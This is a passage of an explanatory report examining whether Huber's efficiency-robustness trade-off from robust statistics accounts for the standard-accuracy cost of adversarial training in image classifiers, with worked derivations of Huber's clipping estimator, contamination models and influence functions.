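# Does Huber's efficiency-robustness trade-off explain the accuracy cost of adversarial training in image classifiers?

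## The question and its terms

Robust statistics deals with data that may be partly wrong. Adversarial training fits an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture, so that small deliberate changes to the picture do not change the label. Both offer protection but perform worse than standard methods when nothing has gone wrong. A robust estimate of the centre of a distribution varies more from sample to sample than the plain average does when the data are clean and Gaussian (following a bell curve). An adversarially trained classifier makes more errors on unaltered pictures than an ordinary classifier does.

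In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber worked out the statistical loss exactly, using an estimator that lies between the average and the median. For classifiers, the loss has been measured by experiment. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found average accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, relative to ordinary models of matching architecture. Bunzel also suggests that a loss of two points may be an acceptable "insurance premium" against attacks, a phrase that would equally describe the efficiency a robust estimator gives up. It is therefore natural to suspect that image classifiers face the same trade-off that statisticians worked out decades earlier.

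The shared word "robust" is weak evidence that Huber's trade-off explains the accuracy cost of adversarial training, because the word has several meanings. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) calls Huber's kind "contamination-robust estimation" to distinguish it from the others.

### Estimators, variance and contaminated data

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at an unknown quantity. Suppose someone measures a rod ten times, in centimetres, and gets

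9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9, 10.3, 10.2, 9.7, 10.0, 10.1, 9.9.

The mean of the ten values is 10.0, and so is the median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth values in order of size. If a slipped decimal point turns the 10.2 into 102, the mean jumps to 19.18, nearly twice the length of the rod, while the median stays at 10.0. A larger error of this kind could raise the mean by any amount without changing the median. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a similar example with five measurements, in which one misplaced decimal point raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 but leaves the median at 6.28.

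Anyone can spot the bad value in a sample of ten and delete it, but automatic rules for doing this are less reliable than they seem. A common rule flags values more than, say, 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's sample, the wrong value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation so much that it is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule does not flag it.

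The median's disadvantage shows only when the data are clean, and only over many repeated samples. If the ten measurements were repeated thousands of times with no slips, each repetition would give a slightly different mean and median. An estimator's variance is the average squared distance of these estimates from their long-run average. For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ, the mean of n observations has variance σ²/n. For large n, the median's variance is about πσ²/(2n), or 1.57 times as much.

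An estimator's asymptotic variance is the limit of n times its variance as the sample size n grows. Multiplying by n removes the effect of sample size from the comparison. Under the Gaussian model, the asymptotic variance is σ² for the mean and 1.57σ² for the median. An estimator's efficiency is the smallest attainable asymptotic variance under a stated model, divided by the estimator's own. The mean attains the minimum under the Gaussian model, so its efficiency is 1, and the median's is 2/π, or about 0.64. The median of 100 clean measurements is therefore about as precise as the mean of 64.

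Whether the mean or the median is more efficient depends on the stated model. If 2 in every 100 observations come from a Gaussian with the same centre but ten times the standard deviation, the mean's asymptotic variance rises from σ² to 2.98σ², while the median's rises only from 1.57σ² to 1.63σ², making the median more efficient.

That mixture is an example of contaminated data. In Huber's model, each observation comes from the assumed distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some other, unknown distribution with probability ε, which is called the contamination fraction. At ε = 0.1, a sample of ten might contain one error like the slipped decimal point. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* also describes a stronger adversary, who looks at the sample first and then replaces good points with bad ones, whereas Huber's adversary can only add bad points. Both models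 limit how many observations are bad but not how bad they can be.

The median's extra error also shrinks as the amount of data grows. With σ = 1 and 100 clean observations, the typical error is 0.100 for the mean and 0.125 for the median. With 10,000 observations, the errors are 0.0100 and 0.0125. The median's error is still a quarter larger, as it is at any large sample size, but the absolute difference is a tenth of what it was. With unlimited data, both estimators converge to the true centre.

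### Classifiers, perturbations and two kinds of accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

An adversarial example is an input that a person can hardly tell from a natural one and that the classifier nevertheless gets wrong. Someone makes it by adding a perturbation δ, a second list of 3,072 numbers, to the picture. The perturbation radius r is the largest size that δ may have, and its meaning depends on how one measures size:

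- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. A radius of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values may move at once.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 0.5 lets one colour value move by half its whole range if nothing else changes. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each value only about 2.3 steps.

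These are the usual settings for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the benchmarks Bunzel compared use an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Radii are not interchangeable between norms. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 value by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

Papers usually write the radius as ε, the same letter as the contamination fraction. This report writes the radius as r to avoid confusing a distance with a share of the data.

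Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst perturbation an attack can find within radius r. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 35 of those. Its standard accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 55%. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, call the difference between the standard and robust error rates, here 35 points, the boundary risk. It is the chance that the model labels a picture correctly but mislabels another picture within radius r of it.

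Unlike the boundary risk, the accuracy cost compares two models. It is the standard accuracy of an ordinarily trained model minus that of an adversarially trained model with the same architecture and data. If the ordinary counterpart of the model above gets 96 pictures right, the accuracy cost is 6 points, regardless of how well the attack succeeds. Papers on robust classifiers often leave out the ordinary counterpart, as Bunzel complains, so readers cannot work out the cost.

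Training means adjusting a model's parameters θ, for a modern network often many millions of numbers, to make a loss L small. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the correct label y of a picture x a low probability. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training pictures:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

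$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

The maximum represents an attacker looking for the permitted change to a picture that most increases the current model's loss, and the minimum represents a defender choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under those worst changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres on this formula and approximates the maximum with a search called projected gradient descent. The search starts from a random point near the picture, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is beyond radius r, the search moves it back within that radius. After several such steps, the altered picture replaces the original in training.

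The search may not find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were close together. This suggests that the search usually gets near the maximum, though an isolated worse perturbation could still exist. The same limit applies to testing, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

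The formula does not make it obvious that standard accuracy should fall. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes, then disputes, one popular view that adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of data augmentation. Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training pictures, such as mirror images, to teach a model what it should ignore. It normally improves accuracy on unaltered pictures, so on this view adversarial training should too, and a fall in accuracy needs a special explanation.

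Huber's work seems a likely source of an explanation because his problem is similar in form. He asked which estimator has the smallest worst-case variance over all the contaminated distributions that ε allows. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas like theirs to the statistician Abraham Wald, so the resemblance has some historical basis. But Javanmard and Mehrabi distinguish the two subjects. Methods in Huber's tradition protect against gross errors in a small fraction of the data. A classifier's adversary acts after training on clean data, using the finished model and a test image to choose a small change to that image.

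The Bayes classifier is defined for a fully known data distribution. It gives each picture its most probable label, which yields the lowest possible standard error. It can still err, since some pictures are ambiguous. A trained classifier normally does worse, partly because it is trained on a finite sample. The population limit is the hypothetical case of unlimited training data, which removes that source of error, so only the objective and the class of available models matter.

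### What an explanation has to do

The suspicion that Huber's trade-off explains the accuracy cost of adversarial training rests on an analogy. Both cases involve an adversary, a worst case and a loss in the ordinary case, so the reason for the loss is probably the same too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes similarities between two systems from the causal relations inside each. Even a long list of similarities can prove little if the causal relations differ. For example, nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light of particular frequencies much as tuning forks give off notes, and they spent years searching the spectra for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory later explained the spectra in an entirely different way.

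Huber's trade-off therefore explains the accuracy lost in adversarial training only if the same mechanism produces both. In Huber's trade-off, that mechanism is sampling variance. An estimator that limits the influence of extreme observations discards some information when those observations are valid, so its estimates vary more from sample to sample. If the errors that adversarial training adds have a different cause, Huber's theorem does not explain them, however similar the two trade-off curves may look.

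The explanation must also account for the size of the loss. A mechanism that can lower accuracy by only a tenth of a point explains at most a small part of a measured loss of eight points.

The explanation should also correctly predict what would happen under other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* calls these "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" and illustrates them with a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. For Huber's trade-off, the natural condition to vary is the sample size. The theory predicts that the extra variance falls in proportion to 1/n and vanishes with unlimited clean data.

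Finally, Huber's trade-off has to be compared with other explanations. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) mentions two: some data distributions put accuracy and robustness in direct conflict, and images contain features that predict the label well but become unreliable under small perturbations. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, point to earlier work on a third, that some model classes are too simple to contain a classifier that is both robust and accurate. Inference to the best explanation means accepting whichever hypothesis accounts best for the evidence. Its well-known weakness is that this hypothesis may only be "the best of a bad lot", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. More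 than one explanation may also hold at once, each accounting for part of the lost accuracy.

Four tests follow.

1. Compare the two problems part by part, and see whether the source of a robust estimator's extra variance has a counterpart in adversarial training and whether protection against one threat carries over to the other.
2. Work out how large an accuracy cost Huber's trade-off could produce, and set it against the measured cost.
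3. Follow the accuracy cost as the training set grows, up to the population limit, where a cost made of sampling variance would have to be zero.
4. Look for cases in which Huber's account and its rivals predict different things, for instance when each observation consists of thousands of numbers, and see which prediction holds.

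## Huber's theorem, with numbers

### How little contamination it takes

John Tukey's 1960 paper *A Survey of Sampling from Contaminated Distributions* worked out how standard estimators behave when a few observations vary more widely than the rest. In Tukey's model, a share 1 − ε of the data is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the remaining share ε is Gaussian with the same centre and standard deviation 3. This contamination is much milder than a misplaced decimal point, because about two thirds of the wide observations fall within 3 units of the centre, where nearly all the clean ones fall too.

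The mean still loses efficiency in this model, where its asymptotic variance is 1 + 8ε, or 1.8 when a tenth of the data is wide. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, puts its efficiency there at about 70%. The median's asymptotic variance is also about 1.80 at that point, so the mean no longer has an advantage over it. A mean computed after dropping the lowest 6% and the highest 6% of the values has an efficiency above about 95% for every ε from 0 to 0.1.

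Estimates of spread turned out to be even more fragile. The standard deviation squares each observation's distance from the centre before averaging, whereas the mean deviation averages the plain distances. For strictly Gaussian data the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation, as the statistician Ronald Fisher stressed in a dispute with the astronomer Arthur Eddington around 1920. Tukey found that contamination of less than 1% makes the mean deviation the more efficient of the two. According to Gerstenberger and Vogel's *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (2014), this surprised most statisticians at the time. Hampel's corrected figure for the crossover is ε = 0.0018. At that level, a sample of 1,000 contains on average 3.3 values more than three standard deviations from the centre, against 2.7 in a clean sample, a difference too small to notice by looking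 at the data.

Tukey reasoned that people notice gross departures from the Gaussian model, so the practical worry is "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality". *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) quotes this phrase from Tukey's 1960 paper.

Real data often contain much more contamination than 0.18%. Hampel concluded from reports on engineering, industrial and medical data that 5 to 10% of the values are usually wrong. Even careful measurements with no obvious errors tend to have slightly longer tails than a Gaussian, and Hampel estimated the mean's efficiency for such series at 80 to 93%.

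### Lost efficiency as an insurance premium

Tukey's numbers measure the loss from taking no precautions against outliers, and Anscombe's *Rejection of Outliers* (1960) examines the loss from the precautions themselves. Since the 1850s, scientists had proposed rules for discarding suspicious measurements and argued about how often a rule should discard one. Anscombe complained that nobody had explained why any particular rejection rate was the right one, and he proposed treating a rule as fire insurance. A householder asks what the premium is, how much protection the policy gives, and how great the danger of fire is. If the premium is moderate and the protection good, the householder does not worry much about the exact danger.

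Anscombe defined the premium as the percentage by which a rule increases the variance of the estimate when every observation is sound and Gaussian. The protection is the reduction in variance, or in mean squared error, when some observations are spurious. In a large sample, a rule that discards values more than 3.14 standard deviations from the mean has a premium of 2%. It discards about 17 in every 10,000 good observations and works well against errors of about five standard deviations or more. Cutting the premium to 1% raises the cut-off only to 3.37. Anscombe pointed out that rounding measurements to the nearest half a standard deviation also adds about 2% to the variance, an increase that people commonly regard as negligible.

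In large samples, Anscombe's premium equals 1/efficiency − 1, so an estimator with 98% efficiency has a premium of about 2%, and the median has one of 57%. Bunzel's "insurance premium" for classifiers is the number of extra mistakes per hundred pictures rather than a ratio of variances.

Anscombe could work out the premium and protection of any given rule, but did not look for the best one. Huber defined "best" precisely and looked for the rule that met that definition.

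### The model and the variance formula

Huber supposed that each observation is an unknown centre θ plus an error, and that the errors follow the distribution

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi + \varepsilon H.$$

Here Φ is the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and H is any distribution symmetric about 0. H could be Tukey's wide Gaussian, or it could put half its mass at −1,000 and half at +1,000. The statistician knows ε but not H. Because H is symmetric, θ stays at the centre of the data, and contamination can only make the estimate more variable. Lopsided errors would also pull the estimate to one side.

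Huber looked for the best estimator among the M-estimators. An M-estimator T minimises the sum of the losses ρ(xᵢ − T) over the observations. The loss ρ(t) = t²/2 gives the mean, and ρ(t) = |t| gives the median. Writing ψ for the derivative of ρ, the minimum is the point where

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i - T) = 0.$$

The function ψ(t) measures how much influence an observation at distance t from the estimate has on it. For the mean, ψ(t) = t, so an observation ten times as far away has ten times the influence. For the median, ψ(t) is +1 or −1, depending on which side of the estimate the observation lies, so its influence is equally strong at any distance.

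The variance follows from this balance of pulls. Suppose the true centre is 0. With many observations T is close to 0, so the sum above is roughly Σψ(xᵢ) − TΣψ′(xᵢ), which makes T roughly Σψ(xᵢ)/Σψ′(xᵢ). The average of the ψ(xᵢ) fluctuates around 0 with variance E[ψ²]/n, and the average of the ψ′(xᵢ) settles down to E[ψ′]. The asymptotic variance is therefore

$$V(\psi,F) = \frac{E_F[\psi^2]}{\left(E_F[\psi']\right)^2}.$$

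*Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) gives the formula and its conditions. The numerator is the noise in the pulls on the estimate. The denominator reflects how quickly the total pull changes as the estimate moves away from the centre. A faster change keeps the estimate closer to the centre.

For the mean, ψ′ is 1 everywhere, and V is the variance of the data, (1 − ε) + εE_H[x²], which has no upper bound. If 1% of the errors are ±1,000, the mean's asymptotic variance is about 10,000 instead of 1, and if they are ±10,000, it is about a million. For any ψ that grows without limit, some H makes the variance arbitrarily large, so the worst case can be finite only if ψ is bounded.

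Suppose, then, that ψ never decreases and always lies between −k and k. Bad observations add at most εk² to the numerator. They cannot reduce the denominator, because ψ′ is never negative. So for every H,

$$V(\psi,F) \le \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,E_\Phi[\psi^2] + \varepsilon k^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2\left(E_\Phi[\psi']\right)^2}.$$

A small k limits the damage from bad observations, but it also flattens ψ over a range where many good observations lie, which shrinks the bound's denominator.

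### Why clipping is the best protection

Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe Huber's problem as a game in which the statistician chooses ψ and an opponent, called nature, chooses F. The statistician loses V(ψ, F) and wants to minimize the largest possible loss.

It helps to begin with an easier game in which the opponent moves first. If the statistician knows F and its density f, the best reply is maximum likelihood, which means ψ = −f′/f. The payment is then 1/I(F), where

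$$I(F) = \int \left(\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)}\right)^2 f(x)\,dx$$

is the Fisher information. The ratio f′/f is the slope of the logarithm of the density. Where that slope is steep, a small shift of the distribution changes the probability of the data a great deal, so the data reveal the centre precisely. The standard Gaussian has I = 1.

If the opponent moves first, its best choice is the distribution F₀ with the least Fisher information. Every ψ has an asymptotic variance of at least 1/I(F₀) under F₀, so no ψ can guarantee a lower variance in the original game, where the opponent moves second. The lecture notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* present reversing the order of moves as Huber's way of avoiding a harder problem.

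What does F₀ look like? The opponent can add observations but cannot remove good ones, so the density must be at least (1 − ε)φ(x) everywhere, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The logarithm of φ is a downward parabola with slope −x. Its slope gets steeper further out, which makes observations in the tails especially informative. The opponent should therefore stop the slope from growing. F₀ keeps the Gaussian shape in the middle, and from some distance k outwards it replaces the parabola with its tangent line:

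$$f_0(x) = \begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x) & \text{if } |x|\le k,\\[2pt] (1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(k)\,e^{-k(|x|-k)} & \text{if } |x|>k.\end{cases}$$

A straight line on the logarithmic scale is an exponential tail. The tangent lies above the parabola, so f₀ respects the opponent's constraint.

Contamination just outside the central region does more lasting harm than enormous errors do, because it mixes with good observations and nobody can separate the two. A statistician who knows that errors of 1,000 occur can discount them almost completely.

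The value of k follows from the requirement that the total probability be 1. The middle part contributes (1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1), and the two tails together contribute (1 − ε) · 2φ(k)/k. Setting the sum to 1 and rearranging gives

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k} - 2\Phi(-k) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The best reply to F₀ is −f₀′/f₀, which equals x between −k and k, −k below that range, and k above it. The statistician clips each residual (an observation minus the estimate) at ±k and chooses the estimate that makes the clipped residuals add up to zero. Residuals within ±k count in full, as they do for the mean, while larger ones count for a fixed amount, as they do for the median.

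The opponent cannot raise the asymptotic variance of the clipping ψ by switching from F₀ to another F. The upper bound in the previous part covers every permitted F, and with this ψ an opponent reaches it by putting all the contamination beyond ±k, where ψ is flat and bad observations add nothing to the denominator. F₀ does this, because its density inside ±k is exactly (1 − ε)φ. The variance of clipping is therefore never higher than its variance under F₀, which is 1/I(F₀), and no other ψ can guarantee a lower one. Neither player gains by changing their choice alone, which is the definition of a saddle point. The same inequality confirms that F₀ has the least Fisher information, because for any other permitted F, 1/I(F) is at most the variance of clipping under F, which is at most 1/I(F₀).

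Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, showed that Huber's minimax result applies to all three commonly studied types of location estimator, not only M-estimators.

### Five per cent contamination, worked through

For ε = 0.05, the right-hand side of the equation for k is 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. At k = 1.5 the left-hand side is 0.039, which is too small, and at k = 1.3 it is 0.070, which is too large. At k = 1.398 it is 0.2148 − 0.1621 = 0.0527, which is close enough.

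On clean Gaussian data, E[ψ′] is the probability that an error lies within ±1.398, or 0.838. The numerator of the variance formula has a part from the errors inside the limits and a part from those outside:

$$E_\Phi[\psi^2] = \big(2\Phi(k)-1-2k\varphi(k)\big) + 2k^2\,\Phi(-k) = 0.418 + 0.317 = 0.735.$$

The asymptotic variance on clean data is therefore 0.735/0.838² = 1.047. The mean's variance is 1, so the efficiency is 1/1.047, or 95.5%, and Anscombe's premium is 4.7%.

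For the worst case, k² = 1.954, and the bound gives

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.735 + 0.05\times 1.954}{0.95^2\times 0.838^2} = \frac{0.796}{0.634} \approx 1.256.$$

The next table compares the clipping estimator with the mean and the median. Except in the clean row, each entry is the asymptotic variance when 5% of the errors come from the distribution named in the left column.

| Contamination | Mean | Median | Clipping at 1.398 |
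|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (clean data) | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.05 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 3 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.17 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | 5.95 | 1.72 | 1.23 |
| Worst symmetric H | unlimited | 1.74 | 1.26 |

Clipping has lower variance than the mean even under Tukey's mild contamination, and lower variance than the median in every row of the table. Most of its worst-case variance is unavoidable, because even a statistician who knew that the errors followed F₀ could not get below 1.256.

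The rod measurements from the earlier example show how the estimator behaves on a single sample. Suppose the measuring instrument has a known standard deviation of 0.2 cm, so the clipping limit is 1.398 × 0.2 = 0.28 cm. On the ten correct measurements, the estimate is 10.00 cm, the same as the mean. The misplaced decimal point that raised the mean to 19.18 cm raises the clipped estimate only to 10.01 cm, and the estimate would still be 10.01 cm if the false value were 1,020 cm.

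The estimator has extra variance on clean data because clipping ignores exactly how far some good observations lie from the centre. About 16% of clean Gaussian errors lie beyond ±1.398, and the estimator clips them as it would clip a blunder. Under the worst-case contamination, it clips about 20% of all observations. Only 5 percentage points of these are bad, so about three quarters of the clipped observations are good. Clipping the good observations adds no systematic error, because clean errors are as likely to fall above the centre as below it.

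### Other contamination fractions

The same calculation for other values of ε gives the following results. Each row's worst-case variance is computed for that row's ε.

| ε | Clipping limit k | Efficiency on clean data | Premium | Worst-case variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Limit ε → 0 (mean) | ∞ | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.945 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 1.065 |
| 0.05 | 1.398 | 95.5% | 4.7% | 1.256 |
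| 0.10 | 1.140 | 92.5% | 8.1% | 1.490 |
| Limit ε → 1 (median) | 0 | 2/π ≈ 63.7% | 57.1% | unlimited |

The mean's worst-case variance is 1 when there is no contamination, but infinite for any fixed contamination fraction ε above zero.

For the contamination fractions that Hampel regarded as usual, 5 to 10%, the premium is between about 5 and 8%. Tukey would have considered this unimportant in practice. Huber reports his view that efficiencies between 90 and 100% are nearly the same for a method's user, and that only its designer should care about another half a per cent. But Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, remark that the median's efficiency of 2/π may be unacceptably low in some applications.

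In practice nobody knows ε exactly, but a wrong guess raises the worst-case variance only slightly. If a statistician expects 5% contamination and clips at 1.398, but the true figure is 10%, the worst-case variance is 1.507, compared with 1.490 at the ideal limit of 1.140. If the true figure is 1%, it is 1.086 instead of 1.065. Many users don't estimate ε and choose k = 1.345 because it gives 95% efficiency on clean data. In Huber's equation, that limit corresponds to a contamination fraction of about 5.8%.

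### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about estimating a single number, θ, from a sample that may contain millions of observations. The clipping limit applies to distances along the number line.

Huber's theorem also assumes that the statistician knows the standard deviation of the clean errors. The threshold k = 1.398 is in units of that standard deviation, so the statistician can't convert it to centimetres without knowing the standard deviation. The ordinary standard deviation of the data is a poor substitute because bad observations inflate it. According to *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)*, Li and Zamar solved the version with unknown standard deviation in 1991, almost three decades after Huber's original result.

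Huber's variance theorem assumes that errors are symmetric, which is the assumption most likely to fail. A slipped decimal point can turn 10.2 into 102, but no comparable mistake would naturally turn another measurement into −82. Such one-sided mistakes cause systematic error, which the theorem doesn't account for.

Loh gives a more general theorem, in which the clean part of the data can have any symmetric density whose logarithm is smooth and concave (curving downwards, as the Gaussian's does). The best ψ is again the maximum-likelihood ψ for the clean distribution, clipped at a constant.

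Finally, the theorem describes large samples. For a fixed sample size, the actual variance is a poor criterion because it can be infinite for every reasonable estimator. With ε = 0.05, the chance that all observations in a sample of ten are bad is about one in ten trillion. If H is spread widely enough, that chance alone makes the variance infinite for any estimator that always lies between the smallest and largest observations, including the median. The asymptotic variance avoids this problem by describing the bulk of the estimates instead of these rare samples.

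Like the median, the clipped estimate has a variance that exceeds the mean's by a fixed percentage at every large sample size, so the absolute difference shrinks as the sample grows. For clean data with standard deviation σ, the mean has variance σ²/n, and clipping at 1.398 adds 0.047σ²/n. The clipped estimate from 105 measurements is therefore about as precise as the mean of 100. Its worst-case variance, 1.256σ²/n, shrinks at the same rate, so under Huber's assumptions it converges to the true centre even when 5% of the data are bad.

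## Which kinds of robustness cost efficiency

Only some kinds of robustness require an estimator to lose efficiency on Gaussian data. If all kinds did, the accuracy lost in adversarial training might be one more case of a general law. Huber's result is often summarized that broadly, as showing that no estimator can be both robust and fully efficient on Gaussian data. Gervini and Yohai (2002), in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, say that the robust methods statisticians had proposed over the previous thirty years lost some efficiency, but their own estimator has one kind of robustness and is still fully efficient.

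### Bounded influence always costs something

The summary holds when "robust" means that no single observation can have unlimited influence. Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis made this idea precise with the influence function. Let T(F) be the value that an estimator converges to when the data have distribution F, and move a small share t of the data to a point x. The influence function is the resulting change in the estimate per unit of t:

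$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{t\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t},$$

where Δₓ puts all its probability at x. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, works this out for the standard estimators. For Gaussian data with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean has IF(x) = x, and the median has IF(x) = ±1.253, depending on the side. An M-estimator has IF(x) = ψ(x)/E[ψ′]. In a sample of 1,000, a stray value at 50 therefore moves the mean by about 0.05 and the median by about 0.00125.

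In large samples an estimator's error is roughly the average of IF(xᵢ) over the observations, so its asymptotic variance is E[IF²]. The influence function must also satisfy a condition. If all the data shift by a small amount s, the estimate should shift by s too. Such a shift multiplies the Gaussian density by about 1 + sx, which moves the estimate by s·E[x·IF(x)], so E[x·IF(x)] has to equal 1. Writing IF as x plus a remainder then gives

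$$E[\mathrm{IF}^2] = E[x^2] + 2E\big[x(\mathrm{IF}-x)\big] + E\big[(\mathrm{IF}-x)^2\big] = 1 + E\big[(\mathrm{IF}-x)^2\big],$$

because the middle term is 2(1 − 1) = 0. Anscombe's premium is therefore the mean squared difference between an estimator's influence function and the mean's. It is zero only if the two functions agree, and a bounded function cannot agree with x everywhere.

Kohl (2018), in *Asymptotic Theory of Robustness*, summarises a more general theorem that any "regular" estimator that attains the minimum variance has the mean's influence function. An estimator is regular if its large-sample error distribution stays the same when the true centre moves by an amount of order 1/√n. This condition excludes the Hodges estimator, for example, which does better than the mean at one value of the centre and much worse close to that value.

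How large is the forced loss? Hampel looked for the smallest variance that is possible when |IF(x)| may not exceed a cap c, a quantity called the gross-error sensitivity. The solution takes only a few lines. For any constant A,

$$E\big[(\mathrm{IF}-Ax)^2\big] = E[\mathrm{IF}^2] - 2A + A^2,$$

so minimising the variance is the same as bringing IF(x) as close as possible to the straight line Ax. The closest function that stays between −c and c is Ax clipped at ±c. It remains to choose A so that the clipped function satisfies the shift condition. The result is Huber's estimator with clipping limit k = c/A. Huber had reached it by minimising the worst-case variance under symmetric contamination, whereas Hampel's problem involves neither a contamination fraction nor an assumption that errors are symmetric.

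The next table gives the cap and the premium for several clipping limits.

| Clipping limit k | Largest influence of one observation | Premium |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (median) | 1.25 | 57.1% |
| 1.140 | 1.53 | 8.1% |
| 1.398 | 1.67 | 4.7% |
| 1.945 | 2.05 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.01 | 0.04% |
| ∞ (mean) | unlimited | 0% |

No location M-estimator can cap an observation's influence below the median's 1.25 standard deviations. Any cap forces some loss of efficiency, but the loss is large only near that minimum and shrinks quickly as the cap rises. A cap of about three standard deviations reduces efficiency by 0.04%. Hampel described the exchange as an arbitrarily small loss of efficiency for a tremendous gain in robustness.

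### One-sided errors and the median

One-sided errors, which Huber's variance theorem leaves out, cause a bias that remains however large the sample is. Huber's 1964 paper also briefly covers this case, showing that the median has the smallest maximum bias of all estimators that shift with the data.

The median's worst case is easy to find. If all the bad observations lie far to the right, the median is the point b₀ that has half of all the data to its left, so (1 − ε)Φ(b₀) = 1/2 and

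$$b_0 = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

For 5% contamination the maximum bias is 0.066 standard deviations, and for 10% it is 0.140.

No other estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data can do better. Suppose the density is (1 − ε)φ(x) up to b₀ and the mirror image of that part to the right of b₀. This is a contaminated Gaussian whose true centre is 0, although it is symmetric about b₀. Its reflection about 0 is also a contaminated Gaussian, with the same shape shifted left by 2b₀, so the estimates for the two distributions must differ by 2b₀. The right answer is 0 for both, so at least one estimate is wrong by b₀ or more.

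Minimising the maximum bias thus leads to the median, which has an efficiency of 64%. To see how much of this loss could be avoided by allowing slightly more bias, Martin and Zamar looked for the M-estimator with the smallest maximum bias at a required efficiency. When the standard deviation is known, the exact solution differs too little from Huber's clipping to matter in practice. Allowing a maximum bias 10% above the median's raises the efficiency to about 85%. Clipping at 1.398 has an efficiency of 95.5% and, at 5% contamination, a maximum bias of 0.088 standard deviations, a third more than the median's.

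The best compromise between variance and bias depends on the sample size. Variance shrinks as data accumulate and bias does not, so with more data it makes sense to accept proportionally more variance in return for less bias. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, looked for the shortest 95% confidence intervals that remain valid under one-sided contamination. At ε = 0.05, the best clipping limit is 1.158 for 20 observations but only 0.552 for 500, and the extra variance on clean data rises from about 8% to about 24%.

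All these compromises concern M-estimators. An anonymous referee of Martin and Zamar's paper pointed out that other estimators can avoid the conflict between bias and efficiency. The referee's estimator uses the mean when the mean and median are within a small distance δ, and shifts smoothly to the median as they move further apart. On clean Gaussian data the mean and median converge to the same value, so with a large enough sample the estimator equals the mean and has efficiency 1. The estimate is never more than 2δ from the median, so its maximum bias exceeds the median's by at most 2δ. This excess can be made as small as one likes by choosing a small enough δ.

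This is consistent with the theorem on influence functions, because the referee's estimator has the mean's unbounded influence function. Even a tiny share of bad data can move it by about δ. If δ = 0.1 and one observation in a thousand lies 100 standard deviations from the center, the estimator shifts by 0.1 and the median by about 0.001. The estimator's shift is small, but it does not shrink in proportion to the share of bad data.

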